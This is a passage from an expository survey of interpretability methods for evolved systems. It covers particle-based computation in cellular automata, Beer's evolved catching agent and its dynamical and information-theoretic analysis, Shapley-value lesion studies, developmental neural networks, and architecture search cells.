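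The next step is to prove that each pattern persists. A pattern counts as a regular domain if the rule always turns a stretch of it into another stretch of the same pattern, and if the pattern can occur anywhere on the ring. The proof needs only four of the 128 entries. Seven white cells give white, and seven black cells give black. In a checkerboard, a cell's neighbourhood is either 0101010 or 1010101, and the rule flips the middle cell in both cases, so the checkerboard shifts by one cell.

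Since the domains only repeat themselves, the analyst can filter them out. A small program, a finite-state machine, reads each line from left to right, tracks which domain it is in, and paints the domains white and the breaks in the pattern black. Because the line is a ring, the machine may have to go round a second time to determine which domain it started in. The filtered diagram shows a few thin lines that move at constant speeds and sometimes collide. These lines are the boundaries between domains, and Crutchfield and colleagues call them particles.

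The analyst then lists each particle with its speed, as in this catalogue for the first particle rule. Positive speeds are to the right.

| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Speed (cells per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | white | black | splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | black | white | 0 |
| γ | white | checkerboard | −1 |
| μ | checkerboard | black | +1 |
| η | black | checkerboard | +3 |
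| δ | checkerboard | white | −3 |

When two particles collide in this rule, the domain between them has shrunk to nothing, leaving a boundary between the two outer domains. If β meets γ, the white between them is gone and black borders on checkerboard, so the product is η. In the same way, μ and β give δ, and η and δ give β. If the outer domains are the same, the particles vanish, as η and μ do between two black regions and γ and δ do between two white ones.

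The algorithm can now be read from the catalogue. Suppose the ring has settled into one white region of 64 cells and one black region of 85. Where white meets black, α splits, and a checkerboard grows in both directions at one cell per step. To reach β, its left edge, γ, must cross 64 white cells, while its right edge, μ, must cross 85 black ones. So γ arrives first, at step 64, and becomes η, which follows μ at three times its speed. η starts 128 cells behind μ and gains two cells per step, so it catches μ 64 steps later, at step 128, and the whole ring is black.

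The checkerboard advances into both regions at the same speed, so it crosses the smaller one first. This lets the automaton compare the regions' sizes without any cell counting.

### A contest between neighbouring regions

A real ring usually settles into many regions, so a single contest can't decide the outcome. Suppose a white region of length $W$ lies to the left of a black region of length $B$, with a β at the far end of each. If the α between them is at position 0, the two β particles are at $-W$ and $B$.

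At step $W$, γ reaches the left β, and the resulting η moves right at speed 3. At step $B$, μ reaches the right β, and the resulting δ moves left at speed 3. Their positions at a later step $t$ are

$$x_\eta = -W + 3(t - W) = 3t - 4W, \qquad x_\delta = B - 3(t - B) = 4B - 3t.$$

They meet when these are equal, which is at $t = \tfrac{2}{3}(B + W)$. Substituting this into either expression gives the meeting point,

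$$d = 2(B - W).$$

The collision leaves a new β at this point, to the right of the original α if the black region was longer and to the left if the white region was.

With $W = 10$ and $B = 14$, η starts from position −10 at step 10 and reaches position 2 by step 14, when δ starts from position 14. The 12-cell gap between them closes at six cells per step, so they meet at step 16, 8 cells to the right of where α was.

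Before the contest, 14 of the 24 cells between the two outer boundaries are black and 10 are white. Afterwards, the black region on the left extends to the new β, making 18 cells black and 6 white, so black's lead grows from 4 cells to 12. The new β stays in place until particles from further away reach it, and it then takes part in a contest between larger regions.

The formula applies only when neither region is more than twice as long as the other. If $B$ is greater than $2W$, η catches μ before μ reaches the right-hand β, and the white region disappears.

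### How the rules go wrong

On one set of 10,000 starts, half with each majority, the first particle rule got 81% of the white-majority starts right and 74% of the black-majority ones. It took 81 steps on average to reach an answer. When it fails, it nearly always gives the wrong answer rather than running out of time.

Crutchfield and colleagues trace the mistakes to two causes, one of which acts before any particles form. In one example, 48% of the cells started black, so the correct answer was white. But by step 8, when the ring had settled into domains, 65 cells were in black regions and only 44 in white ones, with the rest in checkerboards or boundaries. The particles then compared the regions correctly and turned the ring black.

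In other cases, the regions have the right majority but are arranged so that the wrong colour wins. Another start was 52% black and settled into 65 black cells and 61 white ones. Some of the black cells were in islands surrounded by white, and the contests eliminated these islands one at a time until white was ahead. One would expect this from a procedure that compares neighbours, because a small island can disappear without affecting the contests elsewhere. Such arrangements become more common on larger rings, and Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.775 to 0.728 to them.

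The same analysis shows why the second particle rule is weaker. A striped domain (one white cell, two black, repeated) replaces the checkerboard, and black and white exchange roles. The boundary with white on its left and black on its right now lasts, and it moves right at one cell per step. The opposite boundary splits into one particle that stands still and another that moves right at 1.5 cells per step. Relative to the moving boundary, the particle that measures the black region therefore moves at one cell per step, while the one that measures the white region moves at only ½.

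On a ring with 85 black cells and 64 white ones, the second rule cuts off the black region after 85 steps but would need 128 to cut off the white one, so white wins even though black is the majority. (The paper gives about 103 steps for the white region, which doesn't follow from the speed it states, but the black region would still be cut off first.) The first rule reached the right answer from the same start.

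In a local contest, white gains $2W - B$ cells under the second rule, so it grows whenever it is more than half as long as black. With the lengths from the earlier example, 14 black cells and 10 white ones become 8 black and 16 white.

The first few steps may lean towards black, which would partly explain how the rule achieves a performance of 0.766 despite such a strong bias towards white. The ring in the example started with 52% black, or 77 or 78 cells, but settled into 85 black ones. If the two biases partly cancel on small rings, it would be a mistake to judge the rule by its particles alone.

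### Predicting the score from the particles

This explanation could still leave out something important, perhaps a process in the cells that leaves no trace in the filtered diagram. To find out, Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) used a form of the rebuild test in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, building a model that contains particles but no cells.

They ran the automaton on 10,000 random starts, stopping each run once the ring consisted entirely of domains and particles. They call this moment the condensation time, and it comes after about 12 steps on average for the final rule. From these runs they estimated how likely each particle is to follow each domain along the ring. The model uses these probabilities to generate an artificial arrangement of particles, then moves the particles at their listed speeds and replaces any two that meet with the listed product.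 It stops when no particles are left or the time is up, and then checks which colour fills the ring.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that particles have no width, collisions take no time, and no more than two particles collide at once. Crutchfield and colleagues report the model's predictions for the first particle rule, which appeared in generation 64 of its run, and for five of that rule's ancestors.

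| Generation | Measured performance | Predicted from particles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 13 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| 17 | 0.595 | 0.601 |
| 18 | 0.691 | 0.747 |
| 33 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| 64 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The exact match for the final rule is impressive but could be luck. Stronger evidence is that the predictions rise with the measurements over the whole series and that the worst miss has a known cause. From some starting states, the generation 18 rule produces a long-lived pattern that isn't in the catalogue. The model can only begin once this pattern has gone. By then the ring is close to an answer, so the model skips a stage in which the real automaton can still go wrong.

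The test had also failed before. In an earlier version of the model, which Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1996), in *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata*, describe, the prediction for the final rule was only 0.590, against a measured 0.770. That version had the right particles in the right proportions but scattered them around the ring at random. The distances between particles are the lengths of the regions, and the strategy depends on comparing those lengths, so this was the very information that the model should not have thrown away. Once the model reproduced the spacing better, the prediction rose to 0.769. (The change did not help everywhere. For the generation 18 rule, the earlier version had been closer.)

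Still, the model tests only part of the explanation. It takes its opening statistics from the automaton, including any mistakes the automaton made before condensation, so it can't explain why those mistakes occur. It also generates its own starts, so the comparison is between average scores. To show that the particles account for individual errors, one would have to copy the particles from a particular run at condensation and check whether the model gives the same answer as the automaton.

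Hordijk and colleagues also applied the model to a task in which the whole ring has to flash black and white in unison. The best evolved rule did this on every start, but the model predicted a success rate of 0.960. One of the rule's domains is a zigzag that repeats every four cells. The model sometimes ends with the zigzag filling the ring, which can't happen in the automaton because the ring has 149 cells, and 149 is not divisible by 4.

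### What the ancestors add

Everything so far came from running the finished rules. The researchers had also kept the ancestors of the first particle rule, which show how it got its parts. *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, had already divided the typical course of such a search into four "epochs of innovation", each with a new strategy.

In generation 7, the best rules were still default rules, including one that turned every ring white and another that turned every ring black. The search crossed these two, so their offspring in generation 8 had mostly white entries in the first part of its table and mostly black ones in the rest. It turned nearly every ring black but correctly classified a few that started with very little black, so its fitness was 0.61, up from its parents' 0.50.

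This rule already produced checkerboards from some starting configurations. To test whether the checkerboards affected how well the rule did, Crutchfield and colleagues flipped the two entries that keep a checkerboard going, first separately and then together. This is an unusually clean ablation because those entries apply only where seven cells in a row alternate. Fitness and performance did not change, so the checkerboard was neutral. It was still neutral in generation 13, when the best rule was a block-expander with a fitness of 0.82.

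By generation 17, fitness had reached 0.92 and performance 0.595. The same ablation now reduced fitness to 0.86 and performance to 0.54, a drop in performance of about eleven times the measurement's standard deviation.

The checkerboard changed little between generations 13 and 17. In the generation 13 rule, black and white regions already competed through it on some starts, but the rule also produced special boundaries that expanded white blocks until they took over. These boundaries appeared in 86% of a sample of black-majority starts, against 12% for the generation 17 rule. The checkerboard mechanism was therefore already operating in generation 13 but rarely determined the outcome. An analyst who had only the generation 13 rule and the ablation result could easily have dismissed the checkerboard as a useless by-product.

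Crutchfield and colleagues borrow the term exaptation from Gould and Vrba. Biologists use it for a trait that arises with no use, or a different one, and later becomes useful. The checkerboard had no selected effect (in the sense used in the first section) in generation 8, and acquired one later, when rules that depended on it did better. Studying the finished rule shows that the checkerboard is essential, but not that it was once useless.

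The later improvements are easy to describe in terms of particles. In generation 17, the boundary between black on the left and white on the right drifted right at a third of a cell per step, which gave black an unfair advantage. In generation 18, the boundary stood still, and performance rose from 0.595 to 0.691. By generation 33, the block-spreading boundaries had disappeared. The final rule mainly improved the steps before condensation, during which its predecessor had too often turned white-majority starts into mostly black regions.

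None of this would be obvious from the mutations, which are only flipped bits in a table. The particle description made the history understandable, although the researchers could have worked out the final strategy without knowing the history.

In *Complexity by Subtraction*, McShea and Hordijk (2013) later noticed that the particles in a lineage from the same series of experiments also became simpler while keeping their roles. In generation 16, the boundary between checkerboard and white was up to 11 cells wide and cycled through four shapes. By generation 63, it was one cell wide and had a single shape. Wide particles interfere with each other. In the early rule, a collision with fewer than seven cells of clearance from the nearest black–white boundary would shift that boundary in black's favour. In the late rule, four cells of clearance were enough to prevent this.

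The reverse happened with the tone discriminator, where an ancestor with a visible oscillation was easier to understand than the final circuit. In the cellular automata, selection favoured narrow particles and prompt collisions, which also make the diagrams easier to read. That seems to be luck, and there is no reason to expect it from searches in general.

### Why the method worked, and its limits

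Crutchfield and colleagues had several advantages over Thompson and Layzell. They could record every cell at every step without disturbing the run, and they could repeat any run exactly. They also knew that the cells' colours and the rule table fully determine each next step, so no hidden physical effect, such as stray capacitance, could influence the result.

However, full access would not have been enough without the domains. The first particle rule quickly settles into three patterns that are easy to see, and its particles have fixed speeds and only one outcome for each collision. It also behaves very much like a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand for a different purpose. This similarity to a human design may be part of why people could understand it.

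Some domains are much harder to spot. Crutchfield and colleagues illustrate this with rule 18, a simple automaton whose diagrams look random, although every second cell is white over most of the ring and only the cells in between are random. The particles are the places where two such stretches are out of step. They wander at random and annihilate each other when they meet. An algorithm from computational mechanics, ε-machine reconstruction, looks for such domains automatically. But rule 18 also shows that a correct set of particles need not amount to an algorithm, since its particles only wander and vanish.

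Higher-scoring rules can also be messier. Juillé and Pollack evolved the rule that gets 86% right, using a method that adjusted the difficulty of the starting configurations during the search. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, this rule has more complex domains, and on large rings extra particles seem to persist and prevent it from reaching an answer.

Later work made the method more rigorous. In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the number of possible products of a collision has a strict upper limit, which depends on how much information the colliding particles store. This limit helps an analyst check whether a catalogue is complete. In his dissertation, Hordijk proved the particle models correct and derived an expression for scaling them to larger rings. The original project has ended, but the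 approach isn't tied to one task. *Particle-Based Computation*, a set of research notes last updated in 2025, remarks that computation by particles seems to turn up often when people evolve local rules for global tasks.

A more serious difficulty arises when the cells have memory. Knoester, Goldsby and Adami (2014), in *Leveraging Evolutionary Search to Discover Self-Adaptive and Self-Organizing Cellular Automata*, evolved automata for the same majority task, but replaced the rule table with a small network of logic gates in each cell. The gates can write to hidden variables that the cell can use at the next step but its neighbours can't read. The best networks reached an average fitness of about 0.95, and many also worked on rings far larger than the 35-cell rings used in the search.

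When an automaton's cells have hidden variables, two cells with the same colour and identical neighbours can behave differently. A region that looks solid black may contain cells in several internal states, so a filter that reads only colours could classify it as a single domain and miss a particle passing through it. An analyst with access to the hidden variables could treat them as part of each cell's state. But with ten hidden bits, each cell would have 2,048 possible states instead of two, and the domains might no longer be visible.

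## Neural controllers evolved for simulated agents

Researchers evolve neural networks to control simulated animals and robots. Every part of these networks has its own memory, like the automaton cells with hidden variables. Each part's state also varies continuously, so there may be no clear-cut patterns to start from. The network moves a body, which changes what the network senses next. An analyst can still record everything, but has to explain a loop that runs through the network, the body and its surroundings.

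### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) gives an unusually complete analysis of one of these networks. The network controls a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right while objects fall towards it at a constant speed. The agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds.

Seven rays fan out from the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to each other and to two motor neurons. The difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's horizontal speed. The left half of the network mirrors the right half.

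This is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which the state $s_i$ of each neuron changes according to

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sum adds up the outputs of the other neurons, each multiplied by the strength $w_{ji}$ of its connection. The function $\sigma$ keeps every output between 0 and 1. The bias $\theta_j$ determines how easily a neuron switches on, and the gain $g_j$ determines how sharply. $I_i$ is the input from a ray. The time constant $\tau_i$ makes the neuron lag behind its inputs. A neuron that receives only a constant input closes about 63% of the gap to its final state in a time $\tau_i$.

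The search adjusted the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain. It scored each candidate on 24 trials, with higher scores for ending up close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of fourteen runs produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent reached 99.83% after 80 generations and scored 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

This agent first moves under the object and then sweeps back and forth. Under a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops, but under a diamond they end in a large movement away. The sweeping probably helps because seven rays give such a coarse picture that a distant circle and a distant diamond look almost the same.

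### Testing the agent like an animal

Before he looked inside the network, Beer ran the sort of experiments that psychologists run on people and animals. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only at the diamond's corners, three of which the agent can see. He showed the agent objects with all eight combinations of these corners. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, but the bottom corner hardly mattered.

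This suggested that the agent responds to width. Beer then varied the width of ellipses, wedges, diamonds and a horizontal line, and the response followed much the same curve for all. The agent caught objects narrower than about 33 and avoided wider ones, so it caught the circle, which is 30 wide, and avoided the diamond, which is 42.4 wide. "It recognises circles" would therefore be a poor account of what the agent does, although the engineer wanted it to recognise circles and the score rewarded that.

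The agent also caught many objects about 40 wide, although that width should have been well inside the range it avoids. The search had never tested such shapes, so nothing had removed the mistake.

Beer also tested when the agent decides. He swapped a circle for a diamond partway through its fall and recorded whether the agent still caught it, then repeated this with later and later swaps. The outcome switched back and forth several times as the swaps came later, whereas a single moment of decision would have produced only one switch. With circles, the agent was uncommitted at first, largely committed during the first sweep and uncommitted again during later ones. It was firmly committed only when it had almost finished moving into place.

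### Brain, body and object as one system

The state of the full system at any moment consists of 16 numbers: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. As these numbers change, they trace a trajectory through a 16-dimensional space. Analysts of such systems usually look for attractors, which are states that nearby trajectories move towards and then stay in. The full system has no attractors because the object never stops falling.

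The trajectories have 16 dimensions, too many to draw, so Beer tried various combinations of three and found that the object's two coordinates and the output of interneuron 9 gave the clearest picture. The 24 trials form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right, and the bundles wind around each other as the object falls. When the object is a circle, the bundles cross three times and then merge on the agent's midline, so the agent catches it.

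As the object gets wider, the bundles turn earlier, miss the place where they would have merged, and separate. With a full diamond, they cross only twice before separating. But at the odd widths around 40, they merge at what used to be the third crossing, so the agent catches the object.

If that is the cause, the same thing should happen at the second crossing and then at the first as the object gets wider still. Beer therefore expected the agent to catch diamonds in two more ranges of width, and he found both, one from about 47.7 to 54.5 and the other starting at about 59. An analyst who believed only that the agent avoids wide things would have predicted that it would avoid diamonds in both ranges.

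### Freezing the object

The winding bundles show what happens but not what bends them. To explain the bending, Beer separated the agent from its surroundings by imagining an object held still at one position, which makes the inputs constant. The network then does have attractors, all of them equilibria, or states that no longer change. From each equilibrium he calculated the speed the agent would settle at.

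Repeating this for every position of the object gives a map. In some regions the agent moves to centre the object, in others it moves away, and in a central region it comes to rest. Some regions also have more than one equilibrium, and the outcome there depends on the state the network was already in.

A falling object keeps changing the equilibrium before the network can reach it. The neurons respond to where the object was a moment ago, so the agent overshoots the midline, turns round and overshoots again, which produces the sweeps. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants to reduce this lag, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

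The map also explains why width matters. The resting region begins where a centred object touches the middle five rays. Let the outer two of these five have slope $m_6$. At height $y$ they are a distance $y/m_6$ to either side of the midline, so an object of width $w$ touches them once $w/2$ is at least that large. The top of the resting region is therefore at

$$y_{\text{top}} = \frac{m_6\,w}{2}.$$

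A diamond is about 41% wider than a circle, so its resting region begins about 41% higher. The avoidance regions on either side of the resting region are also larger. They meet the diamond's trajectory early and push it outwards, while a circle's trajectory passes them and comes to rest.

Beer turned this into a numerical prediction. Ordinary circle catches begin when the fourth crossing of the midline is about 13.6 units below the top of the resting region. He assumed that the other crossings need the same depth, and solved

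$$\frac{m_6\,w}{2} - y_k = 13.6$$

for the width $w$, where $y_k$ is the height of crossing $k$. He had one measured number from the normal catches, and with it he predicted where all three ranges of mistaken catches should begin. The predictions were fairly accurate.

This also explains the puzzling swaps. Changing a circle into a diamond replaces one map with another but leaves the neurons in the same state. Depending on that state and the object's position, the new map may move the agent towards the object or away from it. No single neuron has to switch at the moment of decision, and Beer found none that did.

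The map can also be misleading if someone forgets that the objects normally fall. When Beer held objects still at a height of 50, the agent centred diamonds and avoided circles, the reverse of its normal behaviour. In an ordinary trial, it would already have caught or avoided the object by then, so the search did not select against this reversal.

### From the map to the neurons

Beer then asked which connections produce the map. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 to objects on the opposite side. Each interneuron pushes the agent away from its own side by exciting one motor neuron and inhibiting the other. When Beer added up the four effects, the sum closely matched the map. The resting region appears because, when an object covers the middle five rays or all seven, inhibition outweighs excitation and silences all four interneurons.

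Eventual silence doesn't guarantee that the agent stops in time, since it may still be moving when it enters the resting region. Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps from left to right. On the last sweep under a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which ends the movement early. Beer predicted that cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object entered the resting region would let the agent continue past the circle. The cut had this effect, and the agent then avoided the circle much as it would a diamond.

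The timing makes this a better test than an ordinary ablation, because a permanent cut could have altered the earlier sweeps. If the agent had then missed the circle, the result would have shown only that the connection matters at some point.

Zednik (2011) argues that some explanations of this kind, including Beer's, describe mechanisms with parts and activities, whereas some philosophers had thought they only state laws that the behaviour obeys. The account of the last sweep supports him, because it identifies the connection and can be used to predict correctly what will happen without it. Beer stresses that the parts don't correspond to the words we use for the task. He found no circle detector or corner detector, and no pattern of activity that represented width.

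His analysis covers a single agent, and the other successful runs may have found different solutions. He had not compared them, though he and others had already compared evolved walking circuits.

In another case, researchers could reduce the dynamics to something simpler. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that smell food before it arrives and must open their mouths only if it is edible. The smell that goes with edible food changes without warning, so the agents must learn from their mistakes. In a successful three-neuron network, the researchers first held a smell constant and found the attractors. Then, during normal trials, they recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment.

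The recorded states fell into distinct clusters. The researchers treated each cluster as a single state and noted which signal led from one to another. This gave them a finite-state machine, a diagram of a few states joined by arrows. The machine has two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food, and the agent switches cycles when the pairing changes. As with particles in the cellular automata, a short, higher-level description could replace continuous or very detailed activity, but only because the states happened to cluster.

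### What the neurons carry

A map of attractors doesn't directly measure which neuron carries which fact about the world, or when. For this, Williams and Beer turned to information theory in work that began with *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents* (2010). The basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable $X$ in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If an object has one of four equally likely sizes, the entropy of its size is 2 bits. A neuron whose output is high for the two larger sizes and low for the two smaller ones carries 1 bit about size. An analyst can calculate mutual information at each moment over many trials to see when information about size reaches a neuron and when it disappears.

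Beer and Williams (2015) applied both kinds of analysis to an agent with a harder task than sorting circles from diamonds. The agent watches one object fall, then has to catch or avoid a second object depending on which of the two is larger. The first object is gone by the time the second arrives, so something in the agent has to preserve the first object's size. Beer and Williams used information theory to track where the neurons held the two sizes over time.

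To analyze the dynamics, they again treated the sensory input as fixed at each instant. Early in the second object's fall, the network has a single attractor, and every trajectory heads towards it. Later the network has two attractors, a change called a bifurcation. The trajectories divide between them, one group leading to a catch and the other to avoidance.

The two accounts describe the same trajectories. A neuron carries information about the first object's size when different sizes lead to different outputs. If the trajectories then converge into groups according to the correct answer, information about the exact sizes falls, but information about which object is larger remains. The information measures show this change, and the attractors explain why the trajectories converge. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer therefore treats the two theories as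 different mathematical descriptions of one system.

Information measures also let researchers compare networks whose inner details differ. *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit* (Izquierdo, Williams and Beer, 2015) studied a collection of models of the circuit that a tiny worm uses to steer towards salt. The neural parameters varied widely between the models, but information about changes in salt concentration followed a remarkably similar route from the sensory neurons to the muscles. Izquierdo and colleagues divided each information value by the entropy of the change in concentration, so that the results ran from 0 to 1. Comparing many models in this way helps to separate the principle of a solution from the incidental details of one network, which the study of a single agent could not do.

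### Information without influence

To measure flow between parts, researchers often use transfer entropy,

$$T_{Y\to X} = I(X_{t+1};\,Y_t \mid X_t).$$

Transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is the information that the present state of $Y$ provides about the next state of $X$, beyond what $X$ itself provides. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin toss at each step. If $X$ copies $Y$, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if $X$ stays the same when $Y$ is 0 and flips when $Y$ is 1, although the mechanism is different. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, distinguish these cases by splitting transfer entropy into state-independent and state-dependent parts. Copying is entirely state-independent because $Y$ alone determines the next state of $X$, while flipping is entirely state-dependent because the next state also depends on the present state of $X$.

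Measuring information flow between two parts of a controller can miss an influence that depends on a third. Suppose $X$ becomes 1 when two independent fair coins, $Y$ and $Z$, differ, and 0 when they match. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is zero, because knowing $Y$ alone leaves $X$ at fifty-fifty, yet reversing $Y$ would always reverse $X$. Conversely, a neuron that copies a sensor but has no outgoing connections carries a lot of information about the sensor and has no effect on behaviour. Information analysis can therefore suggest what a part does, but confirming it takes an intervention.

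Hintze, Adami and others evolve Markov brains, controllers in which logic gates read and write a set of binary variables. This makes the measurements easier, because an analyst can estimate the probabilities by counting states. With continuous neurons, the analyst first has to decide how to divide the outputs into ranges.

Researchers have also tried to define "representation" numerically, in experiments with evolved gate networks and ordinary neural networks. Their measure, $R$, is the information that an agent's internal states hold about its environment beyond what its sensors supply at that moment. On a categorisation task, $R$ rose as the agents adapted. $R$ seems useful for detecting memory of the outside world, but a high value doesn't show that the agent uses the information. A high $R$ would not be enough for Beer, who objects to calling an internal state a representation merely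 because it is correlated with something outside.

### Removing parts in combination

Beer's ablations illustrate how hard it is to judge a part's importance. Interneuron 10 is off most of the time. Removing it barely changed performance on diamonds (99.38% to 99.18%) but reduced performance on circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. Beer traced the drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, and left the neuron out of the rest of his analysis.

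Single ablations can miss redundant parts, as in the doubling program, but they can also exaggerate a part's importance. If removing either of two parts makes a network fail completely, each ablation shows a loss equal to the network's full performance, and the two losses add up to twice that performance.

Aharonov, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, ablated combinations of neurons in evolved controllers. They chose a contribution value for each neuron so that the values together predicted the agent's performance after multiple ablations. These predictions were clearly better than those based on single ablations. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced this procedure with the Shapley value, which economists had developed for dividing a team's earnings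 among its members.

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the performance when only the parts in $S$ are working. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the improvement from adding part $i$ to a group of other parts. The fraction is the probability that exactly this group comes before part $i$ when all the parts are switched on in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average improvement from adding part $i$ over all possible orders.

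Suppose a controller has three parts, A, B and C. A and B are interchangeable and C does nothing, so performance is 1 if at least one of A and B works and 0 otherwise. Removing any one part leaves performance at 1, so single ablations show zero effect for all three. The table shows how much each part adds to performance in each of the six orders in which the parts can be added.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
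|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley values separate the idle part from the interchangeable ones, and they add up to the whole performance.

In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) exhaustively ablated the nodes and connections of a small network that plays an arcade game, and compared the results with those of removing one element at a time. The single ablations gave a biased picture and missed important details, even though the network was small enough to look simple.

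The calculation requires measuring the performance of every combination of parts, and $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations. A computer can test all 16,384 combinations of the 14 neurons in Beer's agent, but the network's 70 connections have about 10²¹ combinations, which is too many to test.

The usual remedy is to sample random orders. Each order of 70 connections requires at most 69 new networks, so 1,000 orders require at most 69,000, but the resulting values have sampling error. If the connections share a total performance of 1 equally, each has a value of about 0.014. As long as each connection always adds between 0 and 1, the standard error after 1,000 orders is at most about 0.004, or a quarter of that value. This is precise enough to find the few important connections but not to rank the rest.

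### Why a contribution is not a mechanism

Suppose instead that A and B are both essential, so that performance is 1 only if both work. The Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so they don't distinguish two essential parts from two spare ones, which an engineer repairing the controller needs to do. Single ablations do better here because they give each spare part 0 and each essential part 1.

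One can recover the difference by calculating the interaction between A and B:

$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two parts is −1 when either can replace the other and +1 when each needs the other. But even a full list of interactions wouldn't show that interneuron 12 stops interneuron 9 during the last sweep. Beer had to look at activity over time and cut one connection at the right moment to find that out.

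The scores also depend on the performance measure. A single score for the circle-catching agent would average over circles and diamonds, obscuring the difference that interneuron 10 makes. Ablating many neurons at once can also push the remaining ones into states that never occur in the intact network. A neuron's measured contribution in those states may differ greatly from its contribution in normal operation, particularly if the analyst clamps the missing neurons at an unusual value.

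Shapley values don't recover the history either. In the earlier program that returns the larger of $x+x$ and $x\times x$, either formula alone removes the whole error of 4 on the test inputs. Each therefore gets a value of 2, even though the search selected only one of them for its effect.

### Two networks that grew

All of these methods rely on the analyst being able to identify the same part from one trial to the next. That isn't possible with the networks Hampton and Adami evolved in *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*. Each genotype is a set of rules that cells follow as they divide on a grid and grow connections along chemical gradients. Growth is partly random, so the same genotype produces a different network each time.

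Hampton and Adami started the search from a genotype they had written by hand. It grew a network that computes NAND, a logical function that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The new task was to compute both the NAND of $a$ and $b$ and the NAND of $b$ and $c$. Hampton and Adami expected the search to duplicate the existing genes and adapt the copies.

In one run it produced a network they called *Stochastic A*, which they were able to explain by going through its genes and tracing its connections. The search had reused nothing from their algorithm. Most of the connections were idle, and the working ones inverted each input and passed it to the output cells. These cells combined the signals with an OR, which is enough because

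$$\text{NAND}(a,b) = (\text{NOT } a) \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } b).$$

Hampton and Adami had not realised that the output cells could act as an OR. The evolved network needed only three time steps, although they had thought the minimum was four.

One especially cryptic gene is active only for about the first three steps of growth, when it makes some cells in the centre connect to one of the outputs. Removing it from a grown network should therefore change nothing, even though the connections it produced are part of the circuit. To reveal what the gene does, an ablation would have to come before the network grows.

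A second run produced *Stochastic B*, which also solves the task. Its cells form stripes that differ each time it grows, and its connections are so interwoven that the network looks as though it should only oscillate. Ablating every combination of its neurons would give each neuron a score, but the next network grown from the same genotype would have no matching neurons to compare.

Hampton and Adami could not explain how *Stochastic B* develops or works, even though they had access to every variable and gene. They recorded which neurons were active for each of the eight possible inputs. When $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0, the second output must be 1. In *Stochastic A*, a neuron that inverts $c$ would be active for this input. In *Stochastic B*, no neuron in the tissue was active, yet the answer was correct. This ruled out the one algorithm they understood, and they had no alternative.

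## Network architectures found by automated search

Hampton and Adami's search evolved rules for growing a network, and some of the genes mattered only while the network was growing. Engineers who search for neural network architectures face a similar situation on a larger scale. An architecture specifies a network's operations and how they connect, but not its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors on examples.

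Automated search selects an architecture for how well it trains. Researchers can ask both why its wiring trains well and what the trained network computes, which requires methods for reading trained weights. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other, because training the same architecture twice from different random weights gives two different networks.

### Inside a searched cell

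Many methods search only for a small module, called a cell, and build the network by stacking copies of it. The most widely used set of possible cells comes from a 2019 method called DARTS. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) describes the structure of these cells. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and has four internal nodes. Each node has incoming connections from two different sources, which can be the cell's inputs or earlier nodes. Each connection applies an operation to its signal, and the node adds the two results. The cell's output is the concatenation of all four nodes' outputs.

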